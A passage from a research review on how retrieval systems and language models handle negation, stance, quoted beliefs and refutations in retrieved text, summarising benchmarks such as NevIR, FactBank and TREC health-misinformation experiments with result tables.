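Weller and colleagues found that bi-encoders gave the two passages in a pair nearly identical embeddings. In all the examples they inspected from ColBERTv1, a late-interaction model, no part of the question had a negation word as its closest match, so a "not" on the page didn't count towards the score.

Scores varied widely between models. The 39 percent came from GritLM-7B, while OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6 percent, slightly below chance. Models that process the question and passages together can also score poorly. Qwen2-1.5B, a small listwise reranker, scored only 11.4 percent. The 77.3 percent came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed.

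Weller and colleagues illustrate the problem with Google's seizure snippet, but better ranking probably would not have prevented that error, because Google had already found the right page.

### Questions that exclude something

Questions can also contain negation. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests retrieval systems on 3,452 questions that rule something out, such as a request for science-fiction films from 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. ChatGPT drafted the questions and 17 workers checked them. Each question comes with one document that answers it and one about the excluded item. Random ordering would rank the right document above the other half the time, and the systems in the main comparison did so for 51 to 68 percent of questions.

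*E-SENS* (2026) explains why questions that exclude an item are difficult for embeddings. Naming the unwanted item makes it prominent in the question, so documents about it get higher scores. A RAG system may then pass the language model the documents the user asked to avoid.

ExcluIR tests whether a system follows the user's wishes, not whether it recognises an author's attitude, but it is still a useful check on whether a model that does well on NevIR has learned something general about negation. According to van den Elsen and colleagues, only cross-encoders and listwise rerankers did reasonably well on both tests. When they fine-tuned one model of each of four types on one test, in each direction, only the cross-encoder, MonoT5-base, also improved on the other.

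They credit this to the cross-encoder's size and to its reading of the question and document together. Neither explanation fits the results for their listwise reranker, Mistral-7B, which is about 30 times larger and also reads the two together but showed no such improvement. They tested only one model of each type, so it is hard to know whether the architecture made the difference.

### Better at negation, worse at finding pages

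Fine-tuning on NevIR raised the paired score to about 50 percent for the bi-encoder and 75 percent for the cross-encoder, but it made ordinary search worse. Van den Elsen and colleagues measured this on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search questions, using the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage. The version of the bi-encoder that did best on NevIR scored only 0.06. For one question about a person, it favoured pages about other well-known people. A version chosen to balance both tests scored 0.20 on search, and its NevIR score was only about one point lower.

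Truong and colleagues saw a milder version of the same trade-off. Their fine-tuning raised MPNet's NevIR score from 8.1 to 40.6 percent but lowered its average score on general retrieval tests from 43.1 to 35.8. *NSFL* (2026) avoids retraining by taking the difference between a passage's scores for the question with and without the negation, then doubling it. This raised paired scores by 19 to 25 points. However, the method needs both versions of the question, and most users type only one.

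NevIR tests passages in isolated pairs, which can hide damage to search. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the pairs back among other passages found by a search. One ranker they had trained only on such pairs preferred the right passage for 56.6 percent of questions, compared with 52.3 percent for a standard mix of embedding and keyword scores. But it pushed the right passage down from an average rank of 4 to 92, where a RAG system would almost certainly never use it.

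Reranking the top 20 results raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 10.8 percent with the standard mix to 43.4 percent with a cross-encoder and 59.0 percent with the language model Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B graded each passage from 0 to 4. For 27 percent of questions, it gave both passages the same grade, usually the highest, so their order depended on the original scores. These ties accounted for most of the remaining errors.

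Some of the ties may be reasonable. Weller and colleagues reported perfect human scores, but from only three people who each ranked ten pairs. Bian and colleagues had people review 76 questions from another part of NevIR, and the reviewers judged the two passages equally good for 19 of them, so a perfect score may be the wrong target.

Keyword search can look better than embedding models on a different kind of test. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents that supported a claim so that they contradicted it. When the edit changed less than 2 percent of the text, the keyword method BM25 scored the original higher in 84 percent of pairs. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and one from Jina, did so in 58 and 56 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

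BM25 probably does this without detecting contradiction. It counts shared words, and rewriting the sentence that supported a claim is likely to remove some words that matched the search. NevIR's rule against giveaway words removed that kind of clue, and keyword matching scored 2 percent there. The embedding result is more informative because it shows that newer and larger models still give a document and its contradiction almost the same score.

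### Asking for one side

A user can also ask directly for arguments on one side. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), Sparacino, Toni and Dejl gave embedding models an instruction followed by a claim. For the garlic example, this might be "Find evidence refuting: garlic drops cure ear infections". The models had to find arguments that addressed the claim and took the requested side.

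BGE-Large, Instructor-XL and Qwen3-Embedding-8B all performed poorly before fine-tuning. On claims held back from training, 39.7 percent of the arguments that Qwen3 retrieved were about the right claim but on the wrong side. That set has almost equal numbers of arguments for and against, so a system that always found the right claim but ignored the instruction about which side to retrieve would be wrong about half the time. The instruction therefore affected what Qwen3 retrieved, but only weakly.

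Sparacino and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on sets of three texts: a request, an argument that fits it, and an argument about the same claim from the opposite side. Qwen3's wrong-side results fell from 39.7 to 2.0 percent. But all three models retrieved more arguments that took the requested side on a different claim, a problem the researchers call *topical collapse*. The table gives results for another set of 150 claims, with arguments written by GPT-5. In the "mixed" training, only a third of the bad examples were opposing arguments about the same claim, and the rest were about other claims.

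| Model | Training | Right claim, right side | Right claim, wrong side | Different claim, right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | None | 48.0% | 29.2% | 12.6% |
| | Opposing arguments | 68.6% | 3.2% | 27.1% |
| | Mixed | 72.4% | 7.1% | 19.6% |
| Instructor-XL | None | 54.1% | 32.8% | 7.5% |
| | Opposing arguments | 71.5% | 4.5% | 22.7% |
| | Mixed | 67.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | None | 62.8% | 28.9% | 5.6% |
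| | Opposing arguments | 84.9% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| | Mixed | 85.9% | 1.8% | 11.8% |

To find out what the models were responding to, Sparacino and colleagues deleted one word at a time from the request and recorded how much its similarity to an argument changed:

> Δ(word) = similarity without the word − similarity with the word

They first added up the sizes of these changes for words in the claim and divided by the total for all words. For Qwen3, the claim's share fell from 75 to 64 percent after training on opposing arguments, so the instruction had gained influence. They also averaged the changes for words such as "refuting". Deleting such a word should make a wrong-side argument look like a better match. It raised the similarity by an average of only 0.036 before fine-tuning, but by 0.238 afterwards. However, deleting a word can leave the request ungrammatical, which may itself affect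 the similarity.

Mixed training reduced topical collapse in every model, but for Instructor-XL it brought back many of the results that took the wrong side. Mixed training worked best for Qwen3. On a larger set of 750 claims, the share of Qwen3's results that addressed a different claim fell from 11.7 to 9.8 percent with mixed training, then to 7.8 percent after the researchers added artificial opposing arguments. These reused most of the original wording so that the model could not rely on differences in style.

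Reranking helped much less here than on NevIR. An off-the-shelf cross-encoder, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, reduced the untuned model's wrong-side results only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent. When it reordered the fine-tuned model's results, wrong-side results rose from 2.0 to 35.3 percent. NevIR's questions resemble the ordinary searches that rerankers train on, whereas "find evidence refuting" is an instruction about what kind of answer to return. A developer who fine-tunes an embedding model to respect stance could lose nearly all the benefit by adding a standard reranker.

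### When does it matter?

Weller and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of NevIR because both passages would be relevant to them. "Do garlic drops cure ear infections?" is such a question. A system that retrieves the myth page for it has worked correctly, and the user gets bad advice only if the language model then misreads the page or an earlier step has cut off the warning. Low NevIR scores therefore don't measure how often assistants turn refutations into support, though they do show that developers can't rely on the ranking to keep rejected claims away from the language model.

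Retrieval alone can cause harm if it omits the refutation. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) tested retrievers with neutral questions on a collection with equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents, and found that they still favoured the supporting ones. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected 3,208 contentious questions with an average of 2.3 perspectives each. Even the best combination of retriever and collection found every perspective for only about 40 percent of the questions. If the missing perspective is the one that debunks a claim, the language model may report the pages it received accurately and still mislead the user.

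A system could reduce this risk by running a second search for pages that disagree. *SparseCL* (2024) trains embeddings so that those of contradictory texts differ sharply in a few numbers instead of slightly in many. Its score combines cosine similarity with a measure of how concentrated the differences are. Computing this score takes much less computation than running a cross-encoder on every page.

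Such methods would also need to recognise many ways of rejecting a claim. "It is a myth that garlic drops cure ear infections" rejects a claim without using "not" or "never". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trained models on single words such as "not", phrases such as "no longer", and prefixes and suffixes, as in "uncomfortable" and "careless". Prefixes and suffixes helped most on their largest test. On a version of NevIR where the model picks one of two passages for each question, training on them raised RoBERTa-large's score from 73.8 to 77.4 percent, while training on single words raised it to 74.7. The two Llama models gained about the same from all three kinds. These scores count each question separately, so they can't be compared with the paired scores above.

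Even a system that handled every form of negation would miss other ways a page can mention a claim without endorsing it. "My neighbour says garlic drops cure ear infections" contains no negation, and neither does the vampire joke. NevIR and ExcluIR don't test for quotations or jokes, and the stance-aware study sorts arguments only into those for and against a claim. Truong and colleagues include hedges, but their training treats a hedged sentence as a good match for the same sentence without the hedge. This makes sense for finding pages on a subject, but it teaches the model to place "garlic drops may cure some ear infections" close to "garlic drops cure ear infections".

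## Can software recognise a text's attitude to a claim?

Language models can often recognise a text's attitude to a claim if the author states it openly and someone asks about it directly. They do worse when the author only hints at a view or when the view belongs to a quoted speaker. Most of the evidence comes from three labelling tasks, in which people label a set of texts and researchers count how often software chooses the same labels.

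### Three ways to label a text

| | Stance detection | Belief detection | Use-mention classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A text and a target, such as a claim or a policy | A sentence | A text that contains a hateful or false phrase |
| Labels | Supports, opposes, or neutral (sometimes "discusses") | For each event and each source: true, false, probable or unknown | Use or mention |
| "My neighbour says garlic drops cure ear infections." | Neutral | Neighbour: true. Author: unknown. | Mention |
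| "It is a myth that garlic drops cure ear infections." | Opposes | Author: false | Mention |
| Usual score | Accuracy or F1 | F1 for exact matches | Error rates |

Use-mention classification gives the neighbour's hearsay and the myth the same label. Stance detection separates them but doesn't record that the neighbour holds a view. Only belief detection records both who holds a view and what their attitude to the claim is, but it is the hardest of the three to score.

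*F1* combines precision, the share of the software's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it finds:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Stance is different from sentiment, which is the general tone of a text. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which has a negative tone but supports the policy.

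Even a short list of labels needs detailed rules. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a study of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, uses a language model to label each treatment in an answer as recommended, neutral, advised against or mixed. "Neutral" means "named without endorsement". Suggesting a treatment as a fallback counts as recommending it, but listing its side effects doesn't count as advising against it. The judging model must label what the answer does, even if the advice seems wrong. The rules are for chatbots' answers, but they could also work for the health pages that chatbots read.

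### Stance in short claims and long articles

Language models are now good at judging short claims. *Finding Common Ground* (2025), a paper on detecting agreement in decision-making meetings, tested six models on an established set of claims. All six did very well, although two LLaMA-2 models had done poorly on the same set in earlier research.

Social media comments are harder. A 2026 competition asked for software that could tell whether a Reddit comment "expresses a conspiracy belief" (Macko, 2026, *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10*). The system in *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026) came twelfth, with an F1 of 0.77.

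News articles are harder still, because journalists often convey a position through their choice of sources and quotations rather than stating it. For *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 Korean analysis and opinion articles on 47 issues, choosing these genres because they are more likely than straight news to take a side. Two trained annotators labelled each article as supportive, neutral or oppositional, and also labelled its headline, first paragraph, last paragraph and quotations.

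Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked to reason step by step, chose the right label for 66.1 percent of the test articles, while guessing would get about a third right. Lee and colleagues then trained a smaller model to label the parts of each article and added its labels to Gemini's prompt, along with six worked examples. Accuracy rose only to 67.8 percent. When they used the annotators' labels for the parts instead, Gemini reached about 78 percent, so much of the difficulty is in labelling the parts correctly. A similar method raised Gemini's accuracy on a set of German articles from 56.6 to 61.4 percent.

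Supportive articles were the hardest to classify. Without the added labels, Gemini got fewer than half of the 323 supportive articles right, calling 128 neutral and 48 oppositional.

A correct stance label can still mislead an assistant, because it doesn't identify whose stance it is. One article in the Korean collection has a headline about animal rights groups welcoming a ban on dog meat. The annotators labelled both the headline and the article supportive, but the headline only reports what the groups think. The label describes the article's slant. An assistant that took it to mean the newspaper endorsed the ban would be attributing the groups' view to the newspaper.

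Other text in the prompt can also interfere with stance detection. In *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025), models labelled a text's stance less accurately when they were also given background from Wikipedia or a web search. This matters for RAG because an assistant normally reads several retrieved passages at once, and they may take different sides.

### Who believes what

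Researchers test belief detection on FactBank, the collection of labelled news described earlier, in which anyone the author quotes is a *nested* source. Under its rules, "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers" needs three entries:

| Source | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Author | said | True |
| Author | phasing out | Unknown |
| Trurit Inc. | phasing out | True |

Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models on this task in 2025 without training them for it. In the *unified* set-up, they used one prompt to explain the labelling rules and ask the model to find the events, identify the sources and choose the labels, reasoning step by step. In the *hybrid* set-up, a smaller model trained on FactBank found the events, and the language model then identified the sources and chose the labels. An entry counted as correct only if the source, event and label all matched.

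| Model | Author's beliefs, unified | Author's beliefs, hybrid | Nested beliefs, unified | Nested beliefs, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 73.2 | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| o1 | 73.2 | **78.9** | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 75.2 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 24.1 | **25.3** |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 17.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 66.0 | 14.4 | 19.9 |

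The scores are F1 in percent. The best earlier system, trained on FactBank, scored 76.6 for the author's beliefs. No one had previously published a separate score for nested beliefs.

A nested score of 25.3 exaggerates how often models misread quoted speakers, because the exact-match rule also rejects correct answers that name the source differently. If a model gets the first two Trurit entries right but gives the source of the third as "it", a reader would understand the answer, yet the model would score 100 for the author's beliefs and 0 for the nested ones. Murzaku and Rambow had GPT-4o convert source names into FactBank's format to reduce such mismatches, but pronouns still caused errors.

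Of DeepSeek R1's 326 nested errors, 150 concerned the events. R1 missed 77 events and added 73 that FactBank doesn't count. Another 123 errors involved the wrong source, and only 53, or 16 percent, were wrong labels.

Some of these errors would be serious in an assistant. R1 often named the author where it should have named the quoted speaker. An assistant that did this could present a neighbour's opinion, quoted by a clinic, as the clinic's own advice. Other errors included labelling offered or planned actions as facts, although we don't know from "Mary offered to buy an apple" whether she bought one.

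People also disagree about such labels. *Finding Common Ground* (Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2023), which is unrelated to the paper on meetings with the same main title, applied a simplified version of FactBank's labels to telephone conversations between friends or relatives. When one speaker asks "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?" and the other answers "No. Not really", the first speaker possibly believes the claim and the second certainly doesn't. Four annotators labelled what each speaker believed and what the two accepted as shared. Their overall agreement was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also differed over which events an utterance contained, so even a person would probably lose points under an exact-match rule.

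Simpler tests suggest that large models can keep track of nested beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a test in which one character has a false belief about a colour and a second character knows the truth. The task is to identify what the second character thinks the first one believes. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so guessing between them would be right 50 percent of the time. Models trained only to continue text failed at every size tested, but models trained to follow instructions passed from about 7 billion parameters upwards, and the most advanced ones made no errors.

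The paper warns that success with one kind of story doesn't prove that a model can do the same elsewhere. News sentences are also much messier than a story about two people and a colour. Still, the result makes it unlikely that models score low on FactBank mainly because they can't represent one person's view of another's belief.

### Reporting a belief without correcting it

A model can recognise that someone holds a belief and still, when asked what the belief is, answer whether it is true. In November 2025, Suzgun and colleagues published a test of 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact. James Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user who believes that humans use only 10 percent of their brains asks, "What fraction of our brain do I believe is being used?" The model explains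 that the idea is a myth instead of answering "10 percent".

The result depended heavily on whose belief it was. According to *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release about the study, models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user wrote "I believe that". When the sentence began "Mary believes that", their accuracy was only 1.6 percent lower for false beliefs, compared with 15.5 percent lower for older models.

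The questions about Mary's beliefs are the better guide to how models handle documents, because web pages also report the views of third parties. The small drop suggests that models from 2024 and 2025 could usually say what a named person believed, even when the belief was false. However, the test states the belief in a single sentence and asks about it directly. In a real document, the name of the person who holds a belief may be several paragraphs away from the belief itself, and users usually ask about the subject of the belief (the ears) rather than the person who holds it (the neighbour).

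The trouble with first-person beliefs is more relevant to the opposite error, in which a model changes what a source endorses. An assistant makes the same mistake as the model in Zou's example if it is asked what a herbalist's page recommends and replies with what doctors recommend.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the cause. They gave ten models with publicly available weights 1,000 statements, half of them false, in the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. They then replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", the models' average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower, but with "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

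Another model sorted a sample of the written reasoning. In 43 percent of cases, the tested model had checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, answers were right 25 percent of the time after such a check and 76 percent without one.

This could have depended on which questions happened to prompt a check, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. Telling the models that their job was "not fact checking" raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, averaged over four expressions such as "believe" and "think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 percent. The models could therefore report beliefs much better than their original scores suggested, but had treated the task as fact checking.

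Model size alone did not determine performance. Without any extra instruction, Llama 3.3 70B correctly acknowledged 93 percent of false beliefs, while the newer Qwen 3.5 35B acknowledged 33 percent. With the instruction, Qwen's score rose to 96 percent. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models from the leading companies.

### How much does "someone said" change?

Another test of recognition is whether a model trusts a claim less when it is hearsay. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a further statement about it was. In separate trials, Jhang added a sentence that made the statement either more or less likely, introduced by "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The table shows how far the models' estimates moved, in percentage points.

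| Added sentence | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, learned | +25.9 | +25.4 | +27.9 |
| Supporting, "someone said" | +23.3 | +24.0 | +24.9 |
| Opposing, learned | −24.7 | −18.6 | −28.7 |
| Opposing, "someone said" | −16.5 | −13.9 | −23.5 |

All three models gave hearsay less weight, so the words "someone said" did influence them. But supporting sentences kept roughly nine-tenths of their effect when presented as hearsay. The reduction was statistically clear in 13 of Jhang's 15 main set-ups, which also included older and smaller models. The difference between supporting and opposing sentences is less certain because Jhang noticed it only after seeing the results.

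Jhang has no human estimates to compare with the models' estimates, so it is hard to tell whether the models gave hearsay too much weight. Discounting it only slightly may be reasonable for remarks about everyday scenes, which are usually true. It would be more worrying if models did the same with medical claims, because a page reporting that an unnamed person praised garlic drops would then influence a model almost as much as a page that stated the cure as fact.

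### Telling use from mention

Gligorić and colleagues ran the main experiments on use and mention in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. They tested the models on their pairs of harmful posts and opposing replies. In one pair, the post calls a COVID-19 vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" and the reply says that this claim "is inaccurate". The models had to classify each post or reply as using the harmful language or only mentioning it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation came partly from social media and partly from people recruited to write them.

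| Model | Hate speech: mentions taken for uses | Hate speech: uses taken for mentions | Misinformation: mentions taken for uses | Misinformation: uses taken for mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0% | 14.8% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 20.0% | 8.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% | 23.4% | 3.9% |

GPT-4 had the lowest overall error rate, but it misclassified more than a fifth of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake less often only because it tended to label everything a mention, including half of the false claims.

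Gligorić and colleagues then asked the models to flag hate speech and misinformation, as a website's moderators would want. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 percent of the replies to hate speech and 10.2 percent of the replies to misinformation. A detector built to find fake news flagged 97.9 percent of the replies to misinformation, so it barely distinguished the claims from the rebuttals.

The two kinds of error tended to occur together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the replies it had earlier mistaken for uses, but only 4.5 percent of those it had correctly called mentions. This doesn't prove that the first error caused the second, because a confusing reply could cause both. In those 4.5 percent, GPT-4 had recognised the mention when asked about it and then flagged the reply anyway. An assistant could likewise recognise a refutation and still leave it out of its answer.

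Better prompts removed many of these errors. The most effective one defined the distinction, stated that mentioning hateful or false language doesn't make a text hateful or false, gave examples, and told GPT-4 to think step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 percent for misinformation. GPT-4 also caught slightly less actual hate speech (77.6 percent, down from 80.0) and misinformation (89.6 percent, down from 92.0). Examples alone produced more than half of the improvement for hate speech and most of it for misinformation.

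Later results on definitions are less encouraging. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small models on three collections of posts, using definitions of hate speech that varied in detail. More detailed definitions helped some models but not others.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, often as a sign of pride or friendship. They tested GPT-4o, three other general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

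These results don't contradict the 2024 experiment, because a reclaimed slur is a harder case than a rebuttal. A rebuttal normally contains words that show disagreement, and a prompt can include an instruction to look for them. Whether a slur is friendly depends on who is speaking and to whom. The post may not include that information, and a definition can't supply it. The same limit applies to a retrieved passage if an earlier step has removed the speaker's name.

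### Which attitudes are hardest to recognise?

Open refutation is the easiest attitude to recognise. In the misinformation experiment, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes on replies with strong words such as "fake", "lying" and "misleading". But the subject could outweigh the wording. The replies it wrongly flagged were unusually likely to contain "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA", as well as explicit words such as "wrong" and "misinformation". Gligorić and colleagues suggest that training meant to stop models from spreading health misinformation had made them more likely to flag the vocabulary itself. A health page that debunks a myth has to use the same vocabulary.

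Quotations are harder for software to interpret. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0 percent of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.8 percent of the others. People who quote tend to repeat the worst parts of what they are rebutting, although the quotation marks should help a model recognise that the words are someone else's. In the Korean news study, removing the labels for the quotations lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 67.8 to 67.6 percent, while removing the labels for the first paragraph lowered it to 61.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that quotations are too short and subtle to interpret easily. Given these results and the misplaced sources in FactBank, software is weaker at identifying who said something than at recognising whether the author is for or against it.

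Implied positions are also hard for software to recognise, such as those in the supportive articles that Gemini called neutral. An assistant that made this mistake would understate the author's support rather than invent it.

The evidence on irony is thinner, and none of these experiments scores it separately. Gligorić and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which language models performed poorly on subtle or non-literal remarks, but those models are even older than GPT-4. The three labelling tasks also have no label for a claim the author has withdrawn, so a model could do well on all of them without detecting any retractions.

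These error rates are weak evidence about current models. The LLaMA-2 failures on short claims disappeared within two years, and the FactBank and use-mention scores come from models that their makers have since replaced several times. Of the tests described here, only Jhang's used models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol, and it measured how much weight they gave to hearsay, not whether they could label it. Repeating the FactBank test on current models would be inexpensive. It would be more informative if the researchers scored the source, the event and the label separately, since a model that calls Trurit "it" now loses the same number of points as one that attributes Trurit's claim to the newspaper.

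## What happens in controlled tests when the retrieved passage rejects the claim?

When a model receives one document that openly rejects a treatment, its answer usually rejects the treatment too. The main evidence is a 2025 experiment on health questions, but we can learn little from it about pages that reject a claim briefly or only quote it. Models do worse when a second passage supports the claim or when the user already seems to believe it.

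### Changing only the attitude

The cleanest test would keep the question fixed and vary only the author's attitude to the claim. Researchers would ask a model whether garlic drops cure ear infections and give it a page whose author says they do. They would then repeat the question with the page edited so that the author only quotes the claim, doubts it or calls it a myth. If the answer stayed the same, the model would have missed the change in attitude.

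Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) ran a similar test in *Knowledge After Collapse*, but with conversations instead of retrieved pages. They pressed models to accept a false answer to a question the models had first answered correctly. They then took 167 conversations in which a model had given in, edited the history and asked again. When the history kept the false claim as an assertion, along with the model's own false answer, the model repeated the falsehood in 70 cases (42 percent). When the history presented the claim as an explicitly unverified quotation, the model repeated it in 13 (8 percent).

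The wording clearly mattered, but the edit changed two things at once. The word "unverified" is a warning, which a page that quotes a neighbour may not contain. Both models were also small (3 and 4 billion parameters), and the effect was larger in the smaller one, Llama 3.2 3B.

Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested RAG systems on real web pages. They collected 611 claims for which Google's top ten results included pages on both sides, according to GPT-4, and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. The right answer was "no" for 486 of them, so the refuting pages were usually right, and a system that always answered "no" would score about 80 percent. They found that RAG systems performed poorly when the two sides differed in credibility, and that adding background on each source helped. But because the model receives both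 sides, a wrong answer may mean that it relied on the supporting page, not that it misread the refuting one.

### Health questions with a known answer

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, supplied one document at a time. Their questions came from the Health Misinformation tracks of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 from the 2020 track, such as whether a pneumonia vaccine prevents the disease, and 27 about other treatments from the 2021 track.

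TREC's assessors had judged web pages for usefulness, correctness and credibility. A *helpful* document agrees with the medical consensus and a *harmful* one contradicts it. The experiment used 422 helpful and 296 harmful documents, plus six sets of misleading documents that a language model had written. One set contained versions of the helpful documents with the facts inverted. Another, called "Liar", contained documents written from scratch to support the wrong answer.

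Six models answered each question with each document. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each answer took the correct side, and its judgements largely matched a second model's (agreement was 0.90 for the COVID-19 questions and 0.82 for the others, where 1 is perfect). The table shows the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions.

| Model | No document | Helpful | Helpful, facts inverted | Harmful | Liar |
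|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 63.0 | 92.6 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 30.6 | 34.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |
| *All six, COVID-19 questions* | 86.3–95.3 | 91.2–95.3 | 64.3–82.9 | 57.9–80.2 | 14.5–31.1 |

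The first six rows are for the general health questions. Models resisted misleading documents much better on COVID-19 questions, perhaps because developers had trained them harder against pandemic misinformation. The other four misleading sets are not in the table. Reworded versions of harmful pages left accuracy on the general questions at 52 to 63 percent, while documents modelled on examples of misinformation lowered it to between 2 and 25 percent.

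Of these tests, the comparison between a helpful document and its inverted version comes closest to a clean test, because the question stays the same while the document supports the opposite answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent with the helpful document to 34.5 percent with the inverted one, so most of its answers changed too. However, the inversion changed the stated facts as well as the author's view of them.

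Questions about treatments that don't work are the most useful for studying attitude loss. The helpful document for such a question refutes the claim that the treatment works, so an answer that recommends the treatment reverses the document's position. Amirshahi and colleagues don't report these questions separately, so each percentage mixes refutations of useless treatments with endorsements of effective ones.

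The totals still limit how high the error rate on refutations could be. GPT-5 scored 98.7 percent, which means 3 of its 229 answers were wrong. If half of the helpful documents were refutations and all three errors fell on them, its error rate on refutations would be under 3 percent. DeepSeek's model made 36 errors when the user's wording assumed the wrong answer, so its error rate on refutations could be as high as 31 percent under the same assumption.

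The Liar documents provide a second, indirect check. They support the wrong answer, so when a treatment is effective, they reject the true claim that it works. Nearly all the answers to the general health questions failed to match the truth, both when the document endorsed an ineffective treatment and when it rejected an effective one. The models must therefore have followed most of the rejections, or at least stopped recommending the treatment.

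The test documents argue for one side, often at length. A model that follows them might still miss a "do not" in a heading or mistake a neighbour's opinion for the author's. High accuracy also doesn't prove that the model used the document, since GPT-4.1 was right 88.9 percent of the time without one. Amirshahi and colleagues have published all the responses, and TREC labels each treatment as effective or not, so someone could separate the refutations without rerunning the models.

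Refutations did worse alongside a competing document. One test gave GPT-4.1 a helpful document and a misleading one, and worded the question to favour the right answer. When the misleading document was a Liar document, accuracy on the general questions was 39.1 percent with the helpful document first and 45.0 percent with it second. Accuracy was 1.7 percent with the Liar document alone, so adding the helpful document made a large difference, but GPT-4.1 still answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

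### What makes a passage convincing?

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this kind of competition with real web pages and older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked the models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and supplied one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's *win rate* was the share of pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported, averaged over both orders and at least five opposing paragraphs.

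Relevance to the question mattered most. Starting a paragraph with "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself substantially raised the paragraph's win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made the paragraph less convincing. A careful refutation could therefore lose to a page that repeats the user's question and answers it wrongly.

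Wan and colleagues removed any paragraph that the tested model interpreted as taking a different side from its label. This was sensible for a study of persuasion, but it limits what we can learn from the study about attitude loss, because it discarded the pages on which a model had misread the author's position.

As in the Korean news study, the labels don't identify who holds a view. The paragraph labeled "no" on aspartame comes from a Reuters article, but much of it quotes sweetener and beverage trade groups.

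Later work has added the names of sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models with publicly available weights two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how much the probability of choosing a table's answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources:

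> source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

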